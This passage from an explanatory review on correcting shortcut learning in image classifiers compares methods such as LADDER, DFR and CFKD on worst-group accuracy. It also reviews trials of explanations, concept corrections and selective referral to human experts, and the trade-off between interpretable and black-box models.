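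5. Score every image by its similarity to the test sentences. If images with low scores have an error rate at least ten percentage points above that of their class, treat them as an error slice.
6. Convert the scores into yes-or-no labels, build a balanced set of held-out images for each suggested feature, and retrain a separate last layer on each set.

For pneumothorax, several of the retrieved sentences mentioned chest tubes, and the language model proposed that the classifier relied on the tubes. The prompt named the disease and the type of image but didn't mention tubes.

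For each new image, LADDER uses the last layer for the suggested feature that best matches the image. This could be a weakness, because a chest X-ray without a tube won't match "chest tube" well, so LADDER may use a last layer balanced for some other feature.

Ghosh and colleagues compared worst-group accuracy on five tasks:

| Task and weak group | Uncorrected | Group DRO | DFR | LADDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
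| Waterbirds (birds on the wrong background) | 69.1% | 87.1% | 88.2% | 91.4% |
| CelebA (blond men) | 62.2% | 88.1% | 87.1% | 88.9% |
| Pneumothorax without chest tubes | 60.3% | 71.1% | 70.5% | 76.2% |
| Breast cancer without calcifications | 69.8% | 72.3% | 71.2% | 76.4% |
| Abnormal mammograms without calcifications | 45.6% | 67.1% | 68.1% | 82.5% |

LADDER reduced the classifier's miss rate for pneumothoraces without tubes from 39.7% to 23.8%. Some of this gain may come from flagging more patients overall. The AUC for the task fell from 87.4% to 86.8%, and the comparison doesn't include false alarms.

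The starting accuracy is also unclear. Elsewhere in the paper, Ghosh and colleagues report an accuracy of only about 31% for pneumothoraces without tubes, compared with 98% for those with tubes. They may have sorted the images differently for that calculation. It's also hard to tell how much of a difference could be chance, because they ran each experiment three times but report a variation of 0.0 on the three medical tasks for all four models in the table.

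Surprisingly, LADDER did better than methods that used true group labels. One reason may be that it trained several last layers, while DFR trained one. Ghosh and colleagues partly checked this by applying their correction to groups found by Domino and another clustering method. LADDER's groups led to higher worst-group accuracy, so the quality of the groups seems to matter too.

### Delzer and Bender's comparison

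Delzer and Bender published the broadest test of these corrections in April 2026. They compared CFKD, RR-ClArC and P-ClArC, which draw on interpretability research, with Group DRO and DFR, which don't. They used five collections of images, each with two classes:

- Squares: the class is the brightness of a small square, and the shortcut is the brightness of the background.
- Smiling: the class is whether a person is smiling, and the shortcut is the boldness of a watermark.
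- Blond: the class is whether a person is blond, and the shortcut is the person's sex.
- Camelyon17: the class is whether tissue contains breast cancer, and the shortcut is a colour tint that differs between two hospitals.
- Follicles: the class is the growth stage of an ovarian follicle, which depends on its layers of cells, and the shortcut is its size.

They made two versions of each of the first four collections. In one, the shortcut matched the class in 98% of images, leaving two rare groups of 1% each. In the other, only one class was tied to the shortcut, leaving one rare group of 1%. Each version had 1,000 images, so each rare group had 8 images for training and 2 for validation. They used the follicle data unchanged, with 1,507 images and a smallest group of 7.8%.

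Delzer and Bender trained one network on each version and then applied every correction to that same network. Group DRO, DFR and the two ClArC methods received the true group labels. The table gives average group accuracy first and worst-group accuracy second, in per cent. The last row averages the nine results above it:

| Data (number of rare groups) | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
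|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares (2) | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares (1) | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling (2) | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling (1) | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
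| Blond (2) | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond (1) | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17 (2) | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Camelyon17 (1) | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
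| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
| Mean | 64.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 48.4 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine versions, and the three methods based on explanations generally beat the other two. This advantage was less consistent on the worst group, where P-ClArC did no better than Group DRO overall. CFKD never had the highest worst-group accuracy on the medical images, and on one version of Camelyon17 it reduced that accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find out why, because judging whether an altered tissue image is realistic takes a pathologist's training.

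The comparison favoured CFKD in several ways. In a hospital, an expert would judge the counterfactuals, but Delzer and Bender used an "oracle", a second network that they had trained on data without the shortcut. This gave CFKD information that the other methods lacked and that a developer with biased data wouldn't have. The oracle also judged four counterfactuals for each training and validation image, or 4,000 for 1,000 images. That would take a person a long time, whereas someone who knew the shortcut could label the groups directly with 1,000 judgements.

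DFR and Group DRO, however, were tested under poor conditions. DFR normally uses images that the network hasn't seen, but Delzer and Bender had none they could use without giving DFR extra data. They instead retrained the last layer on 32 training images, and the network usually already classified most or all of these correctly. On the follicle data, where DFR had 93 images per group, it came second in average group accuracy and first in worst-group accuracy. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it had to correct one that had already memorised its rare cases.

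CFKD also retrained only the last layer in this study, so its lead over DFR must come from the images and the teacher's judgements. This suggests that the uncorrected networks could often detect the real signs of the class, and that DFR had too few useful rare cases to use those signs.

Bender helped originate CFKD, and Delzer co-wrote the 2025 paper on it by Bender and colleagues. The two studies report identical CFKD scores on five data sets, so they don't count as independent confirmation. The networks were all of one type. Each version had only one starting network, so the results don't show how much the scores would vary between training runs.

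### When nobody has group labels

Four of these five corrections require group labels, which a developer often has to produce. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain them with SpRAy, which clusters attribution maps. They got no usable labels for four of the nine versions, including both versions of Blond. On one version of Smiling, SpRAy put 30 images into a rare group, and only 20% of them belonged there.

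SpRAy sometimes grouped images by a pattern other than the shortcut the researchers were looking for, such as a black bar that covered part of a few tissue images, or the background colour of portraits. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers usually drew the boundaries between clusters by hand. They already knew which shortcut to look for, which a developer might not.

For the five versions with usable labels, RR-ClArC's mean worst-group accuracy fell from 57.8% with true labels to 48.4% with SpRAy's labels, while Group DRO's fell from 51.2% to 48.7%. RR-ClArC thus lost its advantage on the worst group when an explanation method supplied the labels. On the follicle data, RR-ClArC lowered the network's average group accuracy from 72.5% to 68.8%. CFKD avoids this problem because it doesn't use group labels, but it needs a reliable teacher.

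### Whether the explanations make the difference

Some methods correct shortcuts without explaining anything. Just Train Twice, from 2021, trains a first network in the ordinary way and notes which training cases it gets wrong. It then trains a second network that gives these cases extra weight:

total loss = Σ (loss on the other cases) + λ × Σ (loss on the cases the first network got wrong), with λ > 1

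If the first network relies on a shortcut, most of its errors will be cases where the shortcut is missing or misleading. The first network must not train for too long, or it will memorise these cases and leave no errors to find. Just Train Twice doesn't need group labels for training, but developers usually use some group labels to choose its settings. In Ghosh and colleagues' comparison, it reached 70.4% on pneumothoraces without chest tubes, about the same as DFR. This was a gain of ten points, compared with sixteen for LADDER. On breast cancer without calcifications, however, it did slightly worse than the uncorrected network.

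Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, developed a more elaborate version of this idea. They train a first network to rely on the shortcut as much as possible. After each pass through the data, they give every case a new weight:

weight = exp(−loss on the case / median loss)

Cases that are easy for the first network gain influence as it trains, and the shortcut works in most of them. This network is then frozen, and a second network is trained with its own scores added to the logarithm of the first network's predicted probabilities. When the shortcut already gives the right answer, the loss is low and the second network learns little from the case. It therefore learns mainly from features that the first network made little use of.

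Fazla and Hashemi give each case two difficulty scores, which are its average losses during the training of the two networks. These averages substitute for a memorization score, which takes more compute and measures how much a correct prediction on a case depends on having trained on that case. They first select cases with a high loss in the first network, since these probably lack the shortcut. They then add ordinary cases, chosen by their loss in the second network, and train a new classifier in the standard way on the selected tenth of the data.

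The table gives overall accuracy first and worst-group accuracy second. The first task uses coloured handwritten digits, and UrbanCars contains cars whose surroundings usually match their type:

| Data | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DFR | Memorization-guided selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 76.0 / 56.6 | 76.6 / 58.7 | 93.7 / 74.2 | 91.8 / 83.4 |
| Waterbirds | 98.0 / 81.2 | 93.5 / 91.4 | 96.7 / 92.1 | 92.8 / 91.9 |
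| MetaShift | 87.3 / 73.2 | 87.6 / 74.1 | 95.2 / 75.2 | 85.0 / 79.4 |
| UrbanCars | 83.3 / 66.0 | 85.6 / 71.3 | 81.0 / 77.5 | 86.9 / 84.3 |

Memorization-guided selection had the highest worst-group accuracy on three of the four tasks and used neither explanations nor group labels. For the digits and Waterbirds, the Group DRO and DFR figures come from earlier publications, so the conditions may differ. Random selection balanced by true group labels did about as well on Waterbirds (92.7%) and UrbanCars (84.0%). On those two tasks, most of the benefit seems to come from identifying the cases that lack the shortcut, and the pattern of losses was enough to identify them.

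Difficult and mislabelled cases both have high losses, so a method that uses loss to favour difficult cases can end up favouring labelling errors. A person who looks at an explanation, such as a counterfactual or a list of retrieved sentences, might notice which cases are mislabelled.

Delzer and Bender included neither Just Train Twice nor memorization-guided selection, so their study can't show whether explanations beat the best methods that do without them. Its most informative comparison is between the two ClArC methods and Group DRO, because these had the same network, the same images and the same group labels. RR-ClArC came out ahead, which suggests that locating the shortcut inside the network can help. However, the researchers also tried many more settings for the ClArC methods. A fair comparison would hold these things equal:

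- the training images, including any held-out or generated ones
- the starting network, unless a method has to train its own from scratch
- the hours of expert work, whether the expert labels groups, judges counterfactuals or reads retrieved sentences
- access to other help, such as an unbiased model or a language model
- the number of settings tried, the rule for choosing among them and the computing time

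It would also need a control for the explanations. Experts would judge counterfactuals in one condition and, in the other, spend the same time labelling new images chosen by a simple rule, such as those on which two networks disagree. If both conditions led to the same worst-group accuracy, the benefit would come from the experts' labels, not the explanations. Bender and colleagues' random teacher doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that wrong labels do harm.

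### Harm to other cases

A correction can help a rare group and still increase the total number of errors. The clearest example in Delzer and Bender's results is Group DRO on the squares with two rare groups. It raised worst-group accuracy from 1.8% to 50.3%, but the average across the four groups reached only 61.3%. Since each rare group scored at least 50.3%, the two common groups averaged at most 72.3%, whereas the uncorrected network was almost perfect on them. In the original mix of images, where the rare groups make up 2%, overall accuracy would fall from about 98% to 72% or less.

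Other losses were smaller. Memorization-guided selection lowered overall accuracy on Waterbirds from 98.0% to 92.8%. LADDER lowered it from 94.1% to 89.8% on CelebA but raised it on Waterbirds. Some loss is expected when the test data contain the same shortcut as the training data, because the shortcut helps on most of those cases. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how harmful each error is.

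Removing one shortcut can also make a network rely more on another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), by Zhiheng Li and others, cited by Ghosh and colleagues, reported this effect in image classifiers whose data contained several shortcuts. Suppose most patients with a chest drain also had their X-ray taken in bed with a portable machine. Balancing the data by drain would make the drain useless as a clue, but the look of a portable X-ray might still predict a pneumothorax. Similarly, an attempt to stop the toxic-comment classifier described earlier from penalising mentions of religion led it to treat them as signs of harmless comments.

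Balancing the data for several shortcuts at once quickly becomes impractical. If two shortcuts are each missing from 2% of a class's images, independently of each other, both are missing from 0.04%, or an expected 0.2 images in a class of 500. LADDER avoids such small groups by training a separate last layer for each suspected feature. CFKD can generate several counterfactuals per image, each changing a different feature, but Delzer and Bender tested it with only one known shortcut per collection. After any correction, a developer therefore needs to measure accuracy again on both the common groups and the rare one, and to repeat the search for error slices on data not used in the correction.

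## Letting people correct predictions in use

Some errors on rare cases will remain after any correction, because developers can't identify in advance every group on which the classifier does poorly. In many settings, though, a person makes the final decision and can overrule the classifier. Showing that person why the model made a prediction may help them recognise when the reasons don't fit the case. For example, a doctor who sees that the pneumonia model lowered its estimate of a patient's risk because of asthma could disregard the prediction.

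Letting people correct predictions can fail if they don't notice that a case is unusual, perhaps because studying the explanation leaves them less attention for the case itself. It can also fail because the explanation may make a wrong prediction more convincing. Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model reached its answer.

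A trial has to measure separately how often people follow correct predictions and how often they overrule wrong ones. Someone who always agrees with the model would score perfectly on the first measure and zero on the second.

### Apartment prices with and without the model's workings

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants predicted apartment prices in New York with the help of a linear model. Predicting prices is not classification, but it raises the same question of whether people overrule a model on an unusual case.

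Some participants saw the model's workings, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom and the $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw only its predictions, which were the same for both groups. The researchers also varied whether the model used two features or eight.

In the first experiment, people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments were unusual, and one of them had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model gave little or no weight to the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to its prediction. A careful person should have estimated much less.

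People who saw the workings of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box followed theirs, although following it more closely would have made them more accurate. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw a model's workings corrected it less than people who didn't.

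| Experiment | People | What was different | Did people who saw the workings correct the model less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high, closer to those in the rest of the country | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before hearing about the model | No significant difference |
| 4, without a message | 397 | People no longer guessed the model's prediction | Yes |
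| 4, with a message | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual number of bedrooms and bathrooms | No significant difference |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered anchoring and information overload as explanations for the gap. In the first two experiments, people could see their guess of the model's prediction while they estimated the price. Those who knew the formula guessed high, which may have raised their own estimates. The formula may also have overloaded people with information and distracted them from the apartment itself. The gap remained in the fourth experiment after the researchers removed the guess, so anchoring can't be the whole explanation. The gap essentially vanished when the message pointed out the odd configuration, which fits information overload.

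The message also led people to correct the model more overall. But the researchers had chosen the unusual apartments, so they knew when to show the message. A system in use would have to detect unusual cases itself. The researchers had also invented the apartment with three bathrooms, so it had no true price. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with the model's help made larger errors than people without it.

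A readable model can still help people find weaknesses in advance. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw from the formula that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they designed the unusual apartments to expose this error. But seeing the formula didn't help people who were judging one apartment at a time.

### Clinicians given a biased model

In a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested medical professionals on a classification task. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read real cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Accuracy was the share of all these assessments that were correct, according to the medical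 news outlet The Hospitalist.

Clinicians first judged two cases without help and were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw six cases with predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for instance to predict pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw attribution maps. For the biased model, the maps highlighted irrelevant parts of the chest X-ray, such as areas of low bone density in patients over 80.

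| Change in clinicians' accuracy, in percentage points | Predictions only | Predictions and attribution maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The maps recovered only about two of the eleven points lost to the biased model, and this difference could easily be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2). Even a recovery of 7.2 points would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without a model. However, the trial gives no sign that the maps made wrong predictions more persuasive, and most of the lost accuracy came from the biased predictions alone.

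A clinician can't tell from a highlighted bone that the model is estimating the patient's age. Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

An average gain could also hide harm to a rare group. Suppose a model is biased on 5% of patients and behaves like the standard model on the rest. If the trial's results carried over, giving clinicians its predictions and maps would raise their overall accuracy by about 3.7 points (0.95 × 4.4 − 0.05 × 9.1), even though their accuracy on the 5% would fall by 9.1 points.

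### Later trials and favourable results

Some trials report that explanations help, but their designs limit what they can show about errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, a favourable trial from 2024, tested only correct advice, whereas *JAMA*'s trial deliberately included wrong predictions. When all the advice is correct, an explanation that persuaded people to accept every prediction would look like a complete success.

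*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time without a model's predictions and 87.7% with them. Adding attribution maps raised accuracy to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

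In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured responses to correct and wrong predictions separately. In their first study, 27 students solved visual puzzles by working out the missing picture in a pattern. They answered alone, then saw a model's answer, and then saw either an attribution map or an explanation written by a language model. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the model's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

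Two larger studies gave each type of support to a separate group of 20 students. One used similar puzzles and the other used verbal reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Each student saw six correct predictions and four wrong ones. Recovery means rejecting a wrong prediction and choosing the right answer instead.

| Task | Support | Agreement with correct predictions | Recovery from wrong predictions | Overall accuracy |
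|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Language-model explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles | Predicted probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT | Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT | Language-model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT | Expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT | Predicted probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the visual puzzles, students recovered from about 13 of 80 wrong predictions when shown language-model explanations and 30 of 80 when shown probabilities. The difference in recovery across the types of support was just short of significance (p = 0.055), and it may have another cause. Different models made the predictions in these two conditions, and one model's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

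The LSAT result is the best evidence here in favour of explanations. Students who saw language-model explanations were more likely both to accept correct predictions and to reject wrong ones, and theirs was the only group to beat the model's own accuracy of 60%. One likely reason is that the question and the explanation were both in words, so students could check each step of the argument against the text. Cohen and colleagues also used a different language model for this study, so they can't say how much the type of task mattered. (They give identical test statistics for recovery and accuracy, so one set may be a misprint.)

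Even in the best condition, students corrected fewer than half of the wrong predictions. The predictions they saw were wrong on four out of every ten questions, and someone who sees a wrong prediction only once in a hundred cases would probably be less alert.

### Correcting concepts instead of answers

A person correcting a concept in a concept bottleneck model only has to judge whether a feature is present, not whether the model's answer is plausible.

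*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to test this, using drawings of robots of two invented types, Glorps and Drents. In the version with a rare class, a robot is a Drent only if it has an open mouth, flat feet and knees. Each feature is common, but only one robot in eight has all three, so a model that always answered "Glorp" would be right 87.5% of the time.

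The images were so small that the models could do no better than guess on two of the three features. To decide which concept to check, the benchmark calculates how likely a correction is to change the predicted class:

responsiveness = Σ over possible corrections of (probability of the correction × 1 if it changes the class, or × 0 if it doesn't)

Suppose the model gives a robot a 100% probability of having an open mouth and flat feet but a 40% probability for "has knees". It predicts a Glorp, and setting "has knees" to present would change the answer to Drent, so the responsiveness is 0.4. The benchmark triggers a request for correction whenever this number exceeds 0.2. If the model had given "has knees" a probability of only 5%, nobody would have checked, and a robot that was actually a Drent would have stayed misclassified.

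No people took part. "Perfect" corrections came from the true concept labels. The "expert" was a simulation that gave the right value 80% of the time for every concept. The table gives overall accuracy for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and three variants, when all the relevant concepts were on the list:

| Model | No correction | Up to one perfect correction | Up to one "expert" correction | All concepts corrected perfectly |
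|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck model | 83.9% | 95.2% | 89.8% | 97.3% |
| CEM | 86.4% | 93.2% | 89.0% | 95.9% |
| ECBM | 86.9% | 83.4% | 82.8% | 93.7% |
| ProbCBM | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 91.6% |

One correction from the simulated expert improved the ordinary model about half as much as a perfect correction. The resulting accuracy of 89.8% is only 2.3 points better than always answering "Glorp", partly because a wrong correction can turn a right answer into an error. These figures don't show what share of the Drents the models found.

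ProbCBM had the highest accuracy before any corrections, but it predicted "Glorp" for every robot, and a single correction rarely changed its prediction. When a person corrects a concept, ProbCBM replaces its internal representation of that concept with a learned list of numbers for "present" or "absent". It learns these lists while being trained to detect the concept in images. If it can't detect the concept, the two lists end up nearly identical, so the correction has almost no effect. A developer choosing by accuracy before corrections alone would have picked the model that gave an expert the least ability to catch rare cases.

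A real expert might also be less useful than the simulated one. In another version of the benchmark, where the two types of robot were equally common, a language model supplied the corrections. Like the simulated expert, it was right about 80% of the time overall, but it did no better than chance on knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. Its corrections achieved 11% of the gain from perfect corrections, compared with 42% for the simulated expert's. Human experts may likewise make most of their mistakes on the signs that are hardest to see.

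Correcting concepts can't make up for one that is missing from the list. In one test, 40% of the robots had a type of foot that was absent from the training data and wasn't covered by any listed concept. With every listed concept corrected, the ordinary model was right on 77% of these robots and 92% of the others. An unusual form of a disease could cause the same problem if doctors never named its distinguishing sign.

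Skirzyński and colleagues found similar benefits and risks on real images of skin lesions. Correcting all the concepts raised accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8% when clinicians had labelled them for training. But when an automatic tool had labelled them, correctly changing just one lowered accuracy from 69.7% to 62.4%. Further tests on the robots suggest that the information leakage described earlier caused this drop.

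### Referring uncertain cases to a person

Instead of showing every prediction, a system can answer only when the classifier is confident and refer the other cases to a person. Researchers call this selective classification. The system answers when the classifier's confidence reaches a threshold, and the share of cases it answers is its coverage. For two classes, a common measure of confidence is:

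confidence = ½ × ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the probability the classifier gives to its predicted class. Confidence is 0 when p is 50% and about 1 when p is 88%.

Referral works well if the classifier is less confident when it is wrong. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, showed that this can be true on average but false for a rare group. The following made-up example illustrates the problem:

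| | Common group | Rare group |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 950 | 50 |
| Correct with no referrals | 900 (94.7%) | 25 (50%) |
| Referred to a person | 95 | 20 |
| Correct among the cases still answered | 840 of 855 (98.2%) | 10 of 30 (33.3%) |

Here the classifier is confident in 20 of its 25 errors on the rare group, so the system refers only the other five to people. It also refers 15 correct answers. Referral improves results for the rare group only if people get more than 15 of these 20 cases right.

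Jones and colleagues tested five collections of images and text in which classifiers relied on shortcuts. Accuracy on the answered cases rose on average in all five as the system referred more cases. For the group that had the lowest accuracy before any referrals, the results were much worse:

- On portraits classified by hair colour, accuracy on this group fell.
- On chest X-rays, photographs of birds and online comments, it sometimes rose and sometimes fell.
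- On pairs of sentences, it rose from 65% to 75% when the system referred half of all cases, while accuracy on the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

They also compared each system with an imaginary one that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but referred cases without regard to group. The real systems did substantially worse than the imaginary ones on the worst group, because that group had unusually many confident errors. The X-ray task was to detect fluid around the lungs, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A classifier that treats a missing tube as evidence against the disease could be confidently wrong about untreated patients.

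Correcting the classifier first can make referral safer. When Jones and colleagues trained models with Group DRO, accuracy was similar across groups before any cases were referred, and referral then improved it for every group. But Group DRO works only for groups that someone has already labelled.

A system can also refer too many rare cases. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that a model is less confident on small groups because it has seen few examples of them, so a single confidence threshold withholds more of the predictions about them. Whether a system refers too few or too many rare cases therefore depends partly on why the classifier struggles with them.

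The choice of confidence measure also affects coverage and errors across groups. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested three models that match images to text, with thresholds meant to answer about 80% of cases. When they measured confidence on bird photographs by the difference between the two highest class scores, coverage of the least-answered group was 13 to 22 points below overall coverage. Using the highest score alone cut this gap to between 4 and 6 points but raised the error rate among answered cases by about 2 points. On another collection, the same change raised the error rate in the worst group by 5 to 7 points. Developers therefore need to measure both coverage and errors by group on their own data.

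Referral also helps only if the person does better than the model. As described earlier, specialists looking at X-rays of patients lying on their backs missed about a third of the collapsed lungs, so referring such cases would still leave many errors unless the patients also had a CT scan. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) compares withholding uncertain predictions with showing them next to a warning flag. It argues that the flag is easier to defend under British equality law, because people in underrepresented groups don't lose the model's help. It leaves open whether the flag leads to better decisions.

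A concept bottleneck model can reduce the work of reviewing referred cases, since a person may only need to check a few concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues tested this with a model that classified images of completed Sudoku puzzles as valid or invalid, with a target of 99% accuracy on the puzzles it answered. On low-resolution images, it answered 58.8% of the puzzles alone and 70.6% when someone could check up to three concepts in each referred puzzle. These checks don't catch the model's confident errors, because it doesn't refer those puzzles.

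### What to show, and in what order

No trial described here tested a complete interface for rare cases, but together they suggest an order:

1. Show the case alone and ask for the person's own judgement.
2. If the case is unusual, say so and name the features that make it unusual.
3. Show the prediction and its probability, along with the classifier's measured accuracy on this kind of case if the developers know it.
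4. Offer the explanation on request, or show it immediately if people can check it against the case.

Asking people for their own judgement first makes them look at the case before the model's answer can influence them. In the third apartment experiment, where people judged first, those who saw the model's workings no longer corrected it less than those who didn't. This is weaker evidence than a direct comparison, because Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues didn't randomly assign people within one experiment to judge before or after seeing the model.

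Judging first may also make people more likely to reject correct predictions. In Cohen and colleagues' first study, when students disagreed with the model, those least confident in their own answer switched to the model's answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for the most confident. Keeping their own answer helps only when the model is wrong.

The notice about unusual features has the most direct support, from the fourth apartment experiment. It should be separate from the probability, because a classifier can give a high probability for a case unlike any it was trained on. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases, and hiding the main model's workings until someone asks for them. The LSAT results are a reason to show explanations without being asked when people can check them for themselves.

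For a concept bottleneck model, the interface could ask the person about the concept most likely to change the prediction, and show the model's value for it only after they answer, so that they judge the image independently. Developers should first test whether corrections change the model's predictions on rare cases, because with ProbCBM they often didn't.

Some rare cases don't look unusual. A classifier that relies on chest drains to detect pneumothorax may confidently classify a small, untreated one as a healthy lung. A developer who knew about this weakness could add a warning whenever the classifier reports no pneumothorax in a patient without a drain. But most patients have neither a pneumothorax nor a drain, so the warning would appear on most X-rays, and clinicians would probably learn to ignore it.

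## Choosing between an interpretable model and a black box

People often fail to catch a classifier's errors on unusual cases, so the developer's choice of model matters a lot. An interpretable model is easier to inspect and edit than a black box. If it makes more errors on rare cases, the developer has to decide whether easier inspection is worth the extra errors.

### Two views of the trade-off

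Researchers disagree about whether readable models have to be less accurate, and Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) summarise both positions in *Improving Explanations*. One side expects simplicity to reduce accuracy. The other accepts this in theory but argues that the loss rarely appears in practice, so developers should prefer readable models by default.

The first position rests on a simple inequality:

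lowest error of any model ≤ lowest error of any readable model

The best possible model overall is at least as accurate as the best possible readable model, because the set of all models includes the readable ones. But nobody can count on finding either with limited data. Training on a limited sample adds error, often more for flexible models. Suppose the best black box would err on 5% of cases and the best readable model on 7%, but limited data adds 4 percentage points to the first and 1 to the second. The trained black box then errs on 9% of cases and the trained readable model on 8%. Even the model with the lowest total error can be worse than a readable one on a rare group.

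Cynthia Rudin argued for the second position in a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Part of the argument concerns Rashomon sets, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) gives a definition:

Rashomon set = all models whose error is at most (error of a reference model + ε)

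The developer chooses the tolerance ε, which determines which models count as about equally accurate. If many different models do, one of them is likely to be readable. Sets of such models can be very large. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) uses a set of about two million decision trees. That set contains only trees, so its size doesn't show that any of them could match a black box. In *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019) point to accurate readable models for credit risk and medical imaging, but acknowledge that such models are not generally easy to construct.

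Rudin also argues that a readable model helps developers find faults in their data, and that fixing these can improve accuracy. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, give an example from additive models that predict deaths in intensive care. One feature measures how well a patient's lungs pass oxygen into the blood. In two of the models, the predicted risk dropped sharply at a value of 332. Doctors usually don't take this measurement in healthier patients, and the missing values had been replaced with the average, 332. These models would therefore underestimate the risk for a sick patient with a true reading of 332. A developer who noticed the drop could add a feature for "not measured" and retrain.

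A third additive model used smooth curves that could not represent such a sudden drop. It underestimated the risk for patients with nearby readings, and its curve gave a much weaker hint of the cause. A readable model can therefore still obscure a fault in the data. Chang and colleagues didn't measure how many errors the repair would prevent, so the example supports Rudin's argument but doesn't show how large the benefit is.

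### Results on tabular data

Readable models are easiest to justify for tabular data, because people already understand columns such as age and blood pressure. The usual black boxes for tabular data are gradient-boosted trees, which combine hundreds of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The strongest readable alternative is often the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model that builds its curves from small trees.

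*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares six models on 40 data sets. On the 24 real ones, EBM, an interpretable model, had an average AUC of 0.908, compared with 0.909 for LightGBM, a popular program for boosted trees. On the 16 synthetic ones, EBM was slightly ahead. Two other interpretable models, which were more compact and easier to read than EBM, trailed the leaders by 0.6 to 1.4 points on average.

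*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports a score of 0.8430 for EBM and 0.8439 for CatBoost, another boosted-tree program. The difference was well within the 0.005 margin the researchers had set in advance. As the title indicates, the type of model mattered less than target leakage, in which some input features reveal the answer.

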